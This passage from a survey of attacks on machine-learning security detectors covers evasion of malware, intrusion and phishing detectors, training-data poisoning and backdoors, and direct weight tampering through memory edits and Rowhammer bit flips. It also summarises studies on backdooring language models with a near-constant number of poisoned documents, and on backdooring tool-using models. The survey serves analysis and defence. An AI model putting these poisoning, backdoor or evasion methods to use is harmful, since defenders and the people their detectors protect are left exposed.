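The researchers also prove that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under constraints that every real item obeys. But a feature-space attack guarantees a real one only if the attacker can also produce any permitted change exactly, which is roughly true when editing pixels but rarely when editing programs. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on attacks against industrial intrusion detectors, concludes that success rates in feature space systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve.

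### The toy detector under attack

The malicious file from the toy example makes the suspicious call and has packed code, so it scores 2.5. Suppose its author can't remove the call without disabling the malware. The author can still choose the other three features, which gives eight possible files.

| Packed code | Certificate field | Common library | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 2.5 | Flagged |
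| Yes | No | Yes | 1.7 | Flagged |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1.5 | Flagged |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.7 | Flagged |
| No | No | No | 1.0 | Flagged |
| No | No | Yes | 0.2 | Flagged |
| No | Yes | No | 0.0 | Passes |
| No | Yes | Yes | −0.8 | Passes |

An attacker can add both benign features without interfering with what the malware does, but this only lowers the score to 0.7, and the detector still flags the file. Unpacking the code as well lowers the score to −0.8, and the file passes.

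Both files that pass the detector are no longer packed. This may hurt the attacker, because packing hides the code from other tools. A signature scanner that saw only compressed bytes before can now search the code itself, so a file might get past the model and still be caught by the scanner. An attacker who keeps both the call and the packing cannot evade this detector. The result of Pierazzi and colleagues implies that no amount of skill in modifying real files will change this.

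The file that scores exactly 0.0 needs one fewer edit, but it passes with no margin, so a slight change to any weight in its score could get it flagged. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore also tested a high-confidence attack, which kept modifying the app until it scored well inside the benign range.

Changing the program can have side effects that undo the attack. If the tool that inserts the library also compresses the program, the program contains packed code again and its score rises from −0.8 back to 0.7. An attacker who worked only with the table would miss this and count the attack as a success.

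The best attack depends on how much effort each change takes. If adding a benign feature takes 1 unit of effort and unpacking the code takes 5, the easiest way to evade the detector is to unpack the code and add the certificate field, which takes 6 units. A defender could raise that total by making the certificate feature harder to fake, for example by checking that the certificate is valid as well as present.

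### Experiments on malware

Drebin resembles the toy detector on a larger scale. It reads yes/no features, such as the permissions an app requests and the web addresses in its code, and computes a weighted sum. Pierazzi and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of Drebin. The attack took pieces of code from benign apps, along with whatever each piece depended on, and inserted them into malware behind a condition that is always false. The inserted code never runs, so the malware should behave as before, but Drebin still counts its features.

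The Drebin detector had caught 5,330 real malicious apps in the test set. Every one that the researchers could rebuild then evaded it, and rebuilding usually took less than two minutes. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which the code-insertion software failed. The main practical check on the rebuilt apps was that they installed and started on an emulator.

Scano, Soi and colleagues argue in *DroidBreaker* (2026) that such checks are far too weak. They found that inserting whole modules often prevents an app from building, and that an app that starts normally may no longer do what its author intended. They rate the share of apps that still work after the 2019 attack as low.

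Scano and colleagues' system makes smaller edits, such as adding one web address or encrypting a string, and discards any edit that breaks the build. It then runs the original and the altered app on a physical phone, with the same simulated taps, and compares their logs and their calls to the operating system. This comparison is much better evidence that the altered malware still works than a changed feature list, though malware that waits for instructions from a server might do very little in either run. Scano and colleagues report high evasion rates against four detectors, both when the attacker has full knowledge of the detector and when the attacker sees only its scores. The edits also roughly halved the number of detections by commercial scanners on VirusTotal.

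*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding recent test of an attacker with limited knowledge. The attacker sees only the verdict, malicious or benign, and may submit each app at most 20 times. The system trains on a surrogate detector to learn which fragment of benign code to add next and when to use a submission. It succeeded for 78.8% of the malware across seven Android detectors, even though the surrogate often differed from the target in design, features or training year. It needed 7.4 submissions per app on average.

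An attack that picked fragments and submission times at random still succeeded 59.4% of the time. Most of the danger therefore seems to come from having a large stock of benign code to add, and the rest from the learned strategy.

McFadden and colleagues worked out in advance how each code fragment changes an app's features, then scored the resulting feature lists. This is a middle case, since every change corresponds to real code, but the reported 78.8% success rate doesn't come from running thousands of rebuilt apps. The fragments came from earlier transplantation work, including Pierazzi and colleagues', and Scano and colleagues found transplantation fragile. The 78.8% is probably best read as the success rate for apps that survive rebuilding.

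*LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (Lan and Nait-Abdesselam, 2025) alters only feature lists. One language model adds a Drebin feature to a malicious app's list, and a second judges the list and explains its verdict. The first model uses the explanation to choose another feature, and the two repeat this until the second judges the list benign. The attacker knows the target detector's features and training method, but not its parameters or training data. The best pair of language models evaded three detectors about 97% of the time.

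The average of about three attempts per app counts rounds between the two language models. The target detector receives only the finished list. Lan and Nait-Abdesselam never remove a feature, and infer from this that the malware would keep working. This inference is reasonable for an extra permission but weaker for an extra system call, because somebody has to write code that contains the call, and that code may have side effects.

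*Learning to Look Benign* (2026) tests an attack on Windows malware detection using both feature lists and real files. Its detector represents each program by the system functions it imports, and it caught 87.5% of malware. Adding 20 imports typical of some kind of benign software to the feature lists reduced this to 30%. On real files submitted to VirusTotal, the attack reduced the number of scanners that flagged a file by 54.5% on average. At that rate, about 18 scanners would still flag a file that 40 had flagged before, so quoting only the feature-list result would overstate the attack's effect on real files.

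### Experiments on network traffic

Attacks on intrusion detectors have produced some of the largest reported drops in accuracy, but some are among the least convincing. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) describes an attack that reduced a detector's accuracy from 99.25% to 48%. The attacker sends slightly altered traffic and monitors the detector's response time, processor load and memory use. The attacker then uses statistical tests to find the features that seem to cause changes in these measurements: a flow's duration, total packets, packets per second and bytes per second. The paper calls this a black-box attack, though an outsider couldn't normally see a detector's processor load.

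The researchers describe injecting the modified traffic into the network, but the algorithm for the final attack adds a fixed amount to each chosen feature. For example, a flow of 100 packets over 10 seconds has a rate of 10 packets per second. Adding 20 packets, 2 seconds and 3 packets per second gives a record of 120 packets over 12 seconds at 13 packets per second, when the true rate would still be 10. The researchers filter out features that are too closely correlated, but the ones they kept are still arithmetically related.

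Another doubt comes from precision, the share of alerts that are correct, which fell from 97% to 48% while the share of attacks caught fell from 97% to 44%. Catching fewer attacks would by itself have lowered precision only to about 94%, so the detector must also have flagged many more benign flows. This suggests that the experiment altered benign flows too, whereas a real intruder can usually alter only their own traffic.

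Even a change made to the packets themselves can fail to reach the model. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) examines attacks that adjust the time between packets. The adjusted traffic lost some of its effect when the researchers saved it as an ordinary packet file and read it back in. Any attack on a real network has to remain effective through a similar process.

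*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes a more realistic attack by Han and colleagues, which changes the timing of malicious traffic and inserts extra packets. The attacker chooses the packets' sizes and protocol layers so that the features computed from them evade the detector, and knows the feature extractor but not the model. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri et al. (2026) changed only the features of recorded flows, without checking them against protocol rules. They present the result as a weakness of the model and don't claim that every altered record could be real traffic.

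### Phishing, and the tricks that attackers use

The gap between features and real items is often smaller in phishing, because the attacker writes the page or email and can change most of what the detector reads. The main limit is that the page or email must still deceive the victim.

Chiper and Ionescu (2025), in *Every Character Counts*, altered the text of phishing emails by swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting up to 10% of the characters. Their attacker could see the predicted class but not the model's parameters. Accuracy fell from 97.7% to 96.0% for the best of three small neural networks and from 93.7% to 91.3% for the weakest. Phishing made up a little under half of the emails they collected, so if the legitimate emails in the test were unaltered, the drop on phishing alone would be about twice as large, but still small. The altered emails are real text, but an email with one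 wrong character in ten might also put off victims.

*Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) tested a detector that analyses the structure of a web page's HTML. The HTML of the test pages had been manipulated to evade such detectors. The study reports that the detector's performance dropped measurably on one of its datasets but was good overall.

People with time and expertise can do much better. In the 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants had to change the HTML of ten phishing pages without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got all ten past all seven detectors. The winners used only 320 queries, but two people spent 42 days on the task. The third-place team, a single person, used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of how much work an attack takes.

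Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for input attacks among real phishing pages. They started from the 9,174 doubtful pages that the commercial detector had sent to analysts. This detector works mostly from images of the page, with separate models for tasks such as recognising logos and finding login forms. Two of the researchers looked through the screenshots for possible attempts to confuse the detector, and stopped when they had found 100, after viewing about 4,600 pages. Most of the pages they rejected were just unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

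They then counted the tricks in the 100 pages, some of which used more than one.

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

An attacker can do all of this without a gradient, or even without knowing that a model is involved. Phishers have used blurring and cropping for decades to defeat text recognition. The researchers concede that they can't prove how an attacker made a given page, but they see little reason to use heavy computation when a blurred logo might work.

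A crude trick therefore counts as an input attack just as much as an optimised one does. An analyst who looks only for faint, mathematically tuned noise will miss most of the examples above. The pages are also further evidence against limits on the size of the change. Removing a logo changes an image hugely, but a phisher can accept that if enough visitors still type in their passwords.

The detector classified these 100 pages with low confidence and passed them to analysts, so they show that the tricks lowered its confidence, not that they beat it. Pages it confidently misclassified as legitimate would have gone through automatically without reaching the analysts. The sample may therefore leave out the most successful tricks, and it can't show how often any trick works. A blurred logo also doesn't prove intent, since some phishers may just have copied a bad image.

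### Signs of an input attack

In an incident, the best evidence is an altered item that the model passes and the unaltered version of that item, if the investigator can find or reconstruct it, that the same model flags. Comparing the two shows what the attacker changed. The failure should also be confined to items with similar changes, and verdicts on all other items should stay the same.

The investigator should run the same pair through a trusted copy of the model, such as the version the vendor released. If the altered item passes the deployed model but not the copy, the deployed model has been changed, and this isn't a plain input attack. If it passes both, tampering after release is unlikely to be the cause, but a backdoor planted before release would produce the same result. An unusual pattern repeated across the altered items is therefore a reason to check where the model came from.

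An attack on a detector's inputs must include some change that affects the verdict. A missed item alone doesn't establish an attack, because detectors miss new malware families and redesigned login pages without any help from an attacker, as the thousands of rejected screenshots show.

The usual signs that a published attack targets a detector's inputs are a fixed model, a search over x′ or δ, and terms such as "evasion", "test time" or "adversarial example". These signs are enough to identify the target, but not to show that an attacker could carry out the attack. The most common misclassification is to count a change to a feature list as an attack on real files or traffic when no real file or traffic could produce that list.

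If no file produces the altered feature values, an attacker can only get them into the model by tampering with the software between the feature extractor and the model. Under the assignment rule, this is an attack on the surrounding system, and it requires far more access than sending an email attachment.

A feature-only study still belongs under input attacks because it is meant to model one. But the record should state what the researchers altered and why they thought the item would still work.

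| Study | What the researchers or contestants altered | Grounds for thinking it still works |
|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues | Android apps | Inserted code never runs, and altered apps start on an emulator |
| Scano and colleagues | Android apps | Original and altered apps behave alike on a phone |
| McFadden and colleagues | Feature lists, using known effects of real code | The attack only adds code |
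| Lan and Nait-Abdesselam | Feature lists | The attack only adds features |
| *Learning to Look Benign* | Feature lists, then Windows files | The attack only adds imports |
| Ennaji and colleagues (2025) | Flow records | Changes are small and pass statistical filters |
| Chiper and Ionescu | Email text | At most 10% of characters change |
| Contest analysed by Apruzzese and colleagues | HTML of phishing pages | Pages must look the same as before |

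## Recognising attacks on the training data

An attacker who can't get a file past the current detector may be able to poison the training data for the next one. The defender then damages the new detector by training it as usual on the poisoned data.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Let P be the examples that the attacker adds to the training set D. The attacker wants to solve

maximise A(θ_P) over all P in Φ

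where θ_P = argmin over θ of L(θ, D ∪ P)

Φ is the set of additions the attacker can make, and A measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker. The attacker looks for the examples that will help most once the defender has trained on them. The second line is ordinary training, which the defender carries out in good faith with P mixed into the data. An attacker who edits or relabels existing examples replaces D ∪ P with an altered set D′.

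Biggio and Roli give two versions of the attacker's objective A. An attacker who wants errors of any kind maximises the model's loss on a set V of clean items, so A = L(θ_P, V). An attacker who wants particular errors relabels those items with the desired wrong labels to give a set V*, and minimises the loss on it, so A = −L(θ_P, V*). For example, an attacker who wants one ransomware file to pass would put it in V* with the label "benign".

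Poisoning takes far more computation than evasion, because testing a single candidate P means training a model. For simple models, researchers can replace the training run with a condition that holds at the end of training, which is that no small change to the parameters reduces the loss any further. Biggio and Roli consider this impractical for deep networks. Attacks on real detectors often choose P by a rule of thumb instead of optimising it.

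### General damage, one chosen item, and backdoors

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals of poisoning attacks. Availability poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify a single item. Backdoor poisoning makes it give the attacker's preferred verdict on any item that carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

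The toy detector gives its malicious file a score of 2.5 because the file makes the suspicious call and has packed code. Suppose the attacker uploads many harmless programs that make the same call, and retraining lowers the weight for that call from 2.0 to 1.2. The file now scores 1.2 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 1.7, and the detector still flags it. If no other weight changes, poisoning alone succeeds only when this weight falls to −0.5 or below, since −0.5 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 0. At a negative weight, the suspicious call would count as evidence that a program is harmless, and getting there would take many poisoned samples.

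The attack fails on the chosen file, but the smaller change still harms the detector more generally. Other malware that makes the call and imports the common library used to score 0.2, and now scores −0.6 and passes.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker might choose the certificate field as the trigger and upload harmless programs that have the call, the packed code and the field. Suppose retraining changes only the field's weight, from −1.0 to −2.5, although real training would shift several weights at once. The malicious file still scores 2.5 without the field, so testing on similar malware without the field doesn't reveal the backdoor. With the field, the file scores 0.0 and passes. The certificate field is a poor trigger because other people's malware sometimes has one, and the defender may notice when that malware starts to pass. A combination of values that few real files share works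 better.

Ordinary accuracy tests reveal general damage much better than they reveal backdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared label flipping with backdoors on small images of digits and clothing. Label flipping visibly reduced accuracy. On the digits, backdoors changed accuracy on clean images by at most about one percentage point, while the trigger worked at least 96.7% of the time in every condition tested. The models were simple and included logistic regression, which Google used to detect phishing. But images are easier to alter than programs, so the success rates may not transfer to malware.

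### Wrong labels and correct labels

Some attackers change only the label, y, as spammers do when they mark their own spam as wanted mail. Others supply a carefully built example whose label is correct, which researchers call a clean-label attack. The harmless programs uploaded against the toy detector are a clean-label attack, because "benign" is the correct label for all of them.

Severi and colleagues argue that someone attacking a malware detector has to poison the training data without controlling its labels. Companies take those labels from pools of antivirus engines, which the researchers considered impossible for an attacker to control.

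*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack that makes small changes to a file's bytes, which can reverse an antivirus engine's verdict but barely alter the features that a learned detector uses. The attack rewrites bytes that affect the engine's verdict in malware to get benign labels, and inserts bytes associated with malware into benign software to get malicious labels. For 30 malicious and 30 benign target files, it generated poisoned samples for which every antivirus-based label tested had flipped. Although the attacker never edits a label, this is still a training-data attack under the assignment rule, because the direct change is to the file and the wrong label follows from it.

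An example's label can determine whether it harms the detector. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) sets up an experiment that adds disguised malware to a training set and varies the fraction with wrong labels. When all the labels are correct, this is adversarial training, a known defence that teaches the detector to recognise disguised malware. The strongest poisoning in the experiment uses the same files with every label wrong.

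### Who can write to the training data

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that an attacker usually can't access an existing training database but may be able to supply new data for it. Supplying data is easier in security than in most fields because security companies collect material from attackers.

| Source | Who can supply examples | Who decides the labels |
|---|---|---|
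| Shared sample collections, such as VirusTotal | Anyone who can upload a file | A vote among antivirus engines |
| Honeypots (decoy systems that invite attacks) | Anyone who attacks them | The operator |
| User spam reports | Anyone who can send an email | Account holders, including spammers |
| Live network traffic | Anyone who can send traffic across the network | Often nobody: whatever raises no alarm counts as normal |
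| A vendor's own vetted files | Staff | Staff |

The last source is the safest but much too small. Severi and colleagues estimate that a commercial malware classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, which is more uploads than anyone can inspect closely. Benign software is especially hard to cover because there is so much of it.

### Poisoning a spam filter

The early experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but the detectors they attacked were simple enough that it is easy to see why the poisoning worked. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. Their attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and the filter always trained on the attack emails as spam, which was the correct label. The attacker wanted the filter to block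 legitimate mail so that the victim would either switch it off or miss a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract.

SpamBayes gives each word w a score

P(w) = a / (a + b)

where a is the share of spam emails that contain w and b is the share of legitimate emails that contain it. Suppose the training set has 5,000 emails of each kind, and a word appears in 1 spam email and 20 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.05, strong evidence of legitimate mail. The attacker now sends 101 spam emails that contain the word. It appears in 102 of 5,101 spam emails, and its score jumps to 0.83. A common word that started in 50 spam emails and 500 legitimate ones only goes from 0.09 to 0.23. (These word counts are invented.)

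The best attack email can be deduced from two properties of the filter's scoring. Adding a word to an attack email doesn't affect any other word's score, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. The best attack email therefore contains every word that the victim's legitimate mail might use. An attacker who knows nothing about that mail would send a whole dictionary, while one who knows what the target email will say needs only the words in it.

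With 10,000 emails in the training set, half of them spam, about 100 attack emails containing the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups made the spam filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attacker controlled 1% of the messages but a much larger share of the text. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined.

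The narrower attack targeted 20 legitimate emails, one at a time, in a mailbox of 5,000 emails. After 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the target's words changed the classification of 60% of the targets.

### Poisoning a traffic detector gradually

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes an attack on a detector that had no labels to corrupt. The detector monitored traffic volumes on a backbone network. It retrained every week, using principal component analysis to summarise a week's measurements as a few main patterns of variation, and raised an alarm when a new measurement differed too much from anything those patterns could produce.

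The attacker planned to flood a victim along one route through the network. During the training week, the attacker sent junk traffic along that route, adding more when the link was already busy. The detector learned that big swings in traffic on that route were normal, so the attacker did not have to disguise the later flood.

The researchers added simulated floods to traffic recorded on Abilene, the Internet2 backbone. The detector missed 3.67% of the floods without poisoning, and 28% after a week in which junk traffic had raised the average volume on the affected links by 10%. The attacker in this test knew only the current volume on the link where the junk traffic entered.

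A sudden burst of junk traffic might raise an alarm, and the detector dropped anything it had flagged from the next week's training data. The researchers therefore tried an attack they called Boiling Frog, which adds a little junk traffic at first and more each week. Each poisoned model accepts slightly more junk than the last. When traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. The detector rejected only about 5% of the junk traffic on the slower schedules.

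These results for gradual poisoning come from simulated traffic, because the real recordings varied too much from week to week for the detector to work consistently even without an attack. The researchers regard the simulation as an easy case for the detector, which makes its failure more serious. But the figures are a poor guide to how long the attack would take on a real network, where ordinary changes in traffic might hide the poisoned data or dilute its effect.

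### How a backdoor gets into a malware detector

Severi and colleagues tested backdoors on EMBER, the predecessor of *EMBER2024*. EMBER's training set has 600,000 labelled files. Their attack has four stages.

1. The attacker uses a model, either the target or a surrogate, to estimate how strongly each feature influences verdicts.
2. The attacker chooses a few features and a value for each. This combination is the trigger.
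3. The attacker gives benign files those values and uploads them. The antivirus engines correctly label them benign, and the defender trains on them.
4. The attacker gives malware the same values and releases it.

The third stage creates a dense cluster of benign examples around the trigger, and the model adjusts its boundary to fit them. Genuine files with similar values counteract this shift, so the attack works best where such files are scarce or the model's predictions are uncertain. Rare values give the attacker more influence over the boundary but make the poisoned examples easier to spot, so the researchers also built less conspicuous triggers from values that real benign files share.

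When the attacker had full knowledge and used an eight-feature trigger and 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set), the strongest attack cut the share of triggered malware that a tree-based detector caught from 100% to under 3%. Accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1% on average.

That attacker could set any feature to any value found in benign files. Many of EMBER's features come from hashing, which makes them very hard to set deliberately in real Windows files, and others depend on one another. The researchers built a tool that could change 17 of the 2,351 features in real programs. Each further limit on the attacker weakened the attack.

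| Attacker's limits | Detector | Triggered malware still caught |
|---|---|---|
| Any feature, full knowledge, 1% poison | Trees | Under 3% |
| 17 features, can only query the model, 1% poison | Trees | 44.6% |
| 17 features, surrogate model | Trees | 54.5% |
| 17 features, surrogate model | Neural network | 56.8% |
| 17 features, surrogate trained on 20% of the data, less conspicuous trigger, 1% poison | Trees | About 89% |
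| The same, 4% poison | Trees | About 60% |

As with input attacks, the most alarming figure comes from the attacker with the fewest practical constraints. But a backdoor that lets through 40% of a malware campaign would still be very useful to an attacker, who can reuse it on new malware until the defender removes the poisoned data. The attack is still data-level because both the poison and the trigger are data.

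### Whether a fixed number of examples is enough

One per cent of EMBER is 6,000 files, but one per cent of a commercial training set of 100 million files is a million, which would be hard to upload without attracting attention. Large training sets protect a detector if the attacker needs to supply a fixed share of the data, but not if a fixed number of examples is enough.

For language models, the success of an attack seems to depend more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were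 not, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to plant a backdoor in a language model that uses software tools. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded, and success became common only at about 1,000. Souly and colleagues had warned that they tested a narrow set of behaviours and hadn't checked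 whether the backdoors would survive the later safety training that commercial models receive.

The figure of 250 can't be assumed to hold for malware scanners or spam filters. The SpamBayes formula shows why the amount of poisoned data needed could differ between detectors, and even between triggers. If the clean training set in the earlier example grows tenfold with the same mix of mail, the same 101 attack emails raise the rare word's score to only 0.36, instead of 0.83. Clean emails that contain the word dilute the effect of the attack emails, so the attacker needs to supply a roughly fixed share of the training set.

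SpamBayes blends each word's raw score with a neutral starting value, and the weight of the raw score depends only on how many training emails contain the word. If an attacker uses a made-up word that no clean email contains, a fixed number of attack emails therefore has the same effect on that word's score however many clean emails are in the training set. One word rarely determines how SpamBayes classifies an email, but the trigger phrases used against language models resemble the made-up word, because ordinary text does not train the model to unlearn them.

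Malware triggers may or may not occur in real files. Severi and colleagues found that their more aggressive method needed only three or four features to produce a combination that no real file in the data had. Their stealthier method deliberately produced triggers that hundreds or thousands of real files shared. The finding by Souly and colleagues probably applies better to triggers that are absent from real files. Their attacker also wrote both the trigger and the response to it, whereas a clean-label attacker controls only the file. They tentatively explain one of their results by suggesting that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned text, which has no obvious equivalent in a detector made of decision trees.

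*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tests attacks on a malware classifier paired with a drift detector, which picks out unfamiliar files for human analysts. To succeed, a malicious file had to get past the classifier and stay out of the 500 files that looked most unfamiliar. The attacker knew a random 10% of the training files and could add only correctly labelled benign files to the training data.

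Adding more poisoned files sometimes made this attack less successful. The drift detector compresses each file into a short summary from which it must be able to reconstruct the file. As poisoned files accumulated, too many summaries crowded the region near typical benign software for the model to distinguish the files, so it moved those with the trigger further out. These files then resembled known files less, and the detector sent them to the analysts.

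Yang and colleagues varied the amount of poison but not the amount of clean data, so their result doesn't show whether the number of poisoned files matters or their share of the training set. A direct test would hold the poisoned files fixed, increase the clean files tenfold or a hundredfold, and repeat this for rare and common triggers. Until someone runs this test on malware data, a vendor shouldn't assume that a large training set offers protection.

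### Evidence of poisoning, and the VirusTotal case

Unlike an input attack, targeted poisoning leaves the item unaltered. The model from before the last retraining flags the item, and the new model passes it. Honest labelling errors and ordinary drift can also cause this change, so it doesn't prove an attack on its own. The investigator also needs to find suspicious examples in the training set, confirm that the defender trained on them, and show that a model retrained without them flags the item again.

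Nelson and colleagues automated the last step with a defence that trained small filters with and without each new email and measured the effect on 50 test messages. Every dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. The test caught all the dictionary emails and raised no false alarms. It failed on attacks aimed at a single message, because they affected only an email that hadn't arrived yet. The test would probably miss a backdoor for the same reason, unless some of the test messages carried the trigger.

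Few real incidents come with evidence of this kind. The best-known candidate is "VirusTotal Poisoning", a case in MITRE ATLAS. According to the summary in PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that someone had submitted many samples of it to a sharing platform within a short time. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023) adds that all the samples had the same compile time and that someone had produced them from one original with an automatic code-rewriting tool. Some of the variants didn't run but still received the family's label.

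This is good evidence that someone uploaded manufactured variants and that antivirus products accepted them as genuine. A detector trained on those labels would learn from broken files as if they were working ransomware. The published accounts don't identify any model that trained on the samples, or any verdict that changed as a result. *added VirusTotal case-study*, one version of the case text, nevertheless states that the samples poisoned the dataset that models use to identify the family. The uploader's purpose is also unknown. Someone might produce such variants to corrupt training data or to test which changes antivirus products notice.

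Biggio and Roli mention an older dispute that also involved VirusTotal. The antivirus company Kaspersky Lab was accused of poisoning competitors' products by submitting files to the platform that would cause false positives. Kaspersky denied any wrongdoing.

Under the assignment rule, the McAfee case is a training-data attack if the uploader needed a detector to learn from the files. Nobody has established that, so the case is best recorded as a suspected training-data attack with no demonstrated effect on a model. The evidence doesn't support counting it as a confirmed real-world case of successful poisoning.

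## Recognising attacks on the model itself

An attacker who can write to the model doesn't have to disguise a file or wait for a retraining run. In the toy detector, changing only the bias from −1.0 to −3.6 takes the malicious file with the suspicious call and packed code from 2.5 to

2.0 + 1.5 − 3.6 = −0.1

and the detector passes it. The file and the training set are exactly as they were.

This edit works but is easy to notice. The bias counts towards every file's score, and 2.5 was the highest score any file could get, so the edited detector passes everything. It used to flag 7 of the 16 possible combinations of features, and an operator would see the alerts stop. Changing the weight for packed code from 1.5 to −1.0 would be harder to notice. The malicious file would score exactly 0.0 and pass, and the detector would still flag unpacked files that make the suspicious call, unless they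 also had a certificate field.

For changes to the parameters, the attacker's problem is to

maximise A(θ + Δ) over all Δ in C

where A again measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker, and C is the set of changes that the attacker's access allows. An insider might be able to change every parameter, and an attacker who relies on a memory fault might be able to change one bit. Unlike the poisoning problem, this one has no training step between the attacker's choice and the model. An attack on the architecture changes f instead of θ.

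### Edited parameters

In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) edited the weights of a neural network that uses 135 features to detect malicious PDFs. Their attacker can run programs as an administrator on the victim's machine and knows the network's weights, perhaps from taking apart another copy of the product. The attacker retrains a copy of the network on examples that carry a trigger, but lets only a small block of neighbouring weights change. A program then overwrites the same block in the running detector's memory with the new weights.

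The attack changed 10 of the network's 107,400 parameters, which lowered its accuracy on ordinary PDFs from 96.5% to 95.5%. The trigger was an unremarkable pair of feature values, one of them an author field of length 5. Adding it to every PDF in the test set raised the share classified as benign from 54% to 93%. Half of the test set was benign, so at least 86% of the malicious PDFs must have been classified as benign.

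The attacker used poisoned examples to work out the new weights, then changed the model directly. The victim never trained on those examples. The malicious PDF must also carry the trigger, so the complete attack is hybrid. The edit to the toy detector's bias is purely model-level because it works without any change to the file.

An intruder with administrator rights could more easily switch the detector off than alter its weights, but a detector that keeps running attracts less attention than one that has stopped. Costales and colleagues also argue that analysts can eventually work out what malicious program code does, but may never work out what a few altered weights do. Altering the weights therefore makes more sense for an intruder who plans to stay for months than for one who needs only ten minutes.

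The traces depend on where the attacker edited the model. If the attacker changed only the running program's memory, the model file on disk still matches the vendor's release, and restarting the detector reloads the original weights. Malware that passes before a restart but is caught afterwards therefore suggests an edit in memory. If the attacker edited the file, comparing it with the release shows the difference, and a restart reloads the edited weights.

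### Memory faults

Rowhammer is a technique for changing memory that a program has no permission to write to. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. Repeatedly accessing one row drains charge from the rows beside it and flips some vulnerable bits. The attacker needs to run an ordinary program on the same machine as the model and get the model's weights stored where those vulnerable bits are.

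The choice of bit matters more than the number of flips. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) found that 13 well-chosen flips among 93 million bits reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while 100 random flips reduced it by less than 1%. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) did comparable damage with a single flip on a real NVIDIA graphics card. All five image classifiers they tested fell from accuracies between 57% and 80% to 0.12% or less on unaltered images. These are the most damaging results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight. On average, eight attempts were enough to destroy over 99% of a model's accuracy.

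One flip can have such a large effect because of how computers store numbers. In the 16-bit format these models used, flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a small number by 65,536. If the toy detector stored its weights this way, one flip could turn the −0.8 for the common library into about −52,400, and every file that imports the library would pass. Flips in less significant bits barely affected any of the five classifiers.

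The attack worked under narrow conditions. Lin and colleagues found eight bits they could flip in the part of the card they tested, and none on two other types of card. They also assumed that the owner had turned off error-correcting memory, which repairs single flips. That protection now looks weaker. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced up to 23,500 times as many flips, including some that error correction couldn't repair. With error correction on, they crashed a card and gained full control of a system, but did not test the effect on a model.

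In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) present OneFlip, an attack that plants a backdoor by flipping one bit. The attacker chooses a weight in the network's last layer that a flip would enlarge, for example from 0.75 to 1.5, then searches for a trigger that raises the signal reaching that weight, say from 0.1 to 10. After the flip, an ordinary image adds 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 to the score for the attacker's chosen class, and an image with the trigger adds 10 × 1.5 = 15. Across four image datasets, the trigger worked 99.6% of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06%.

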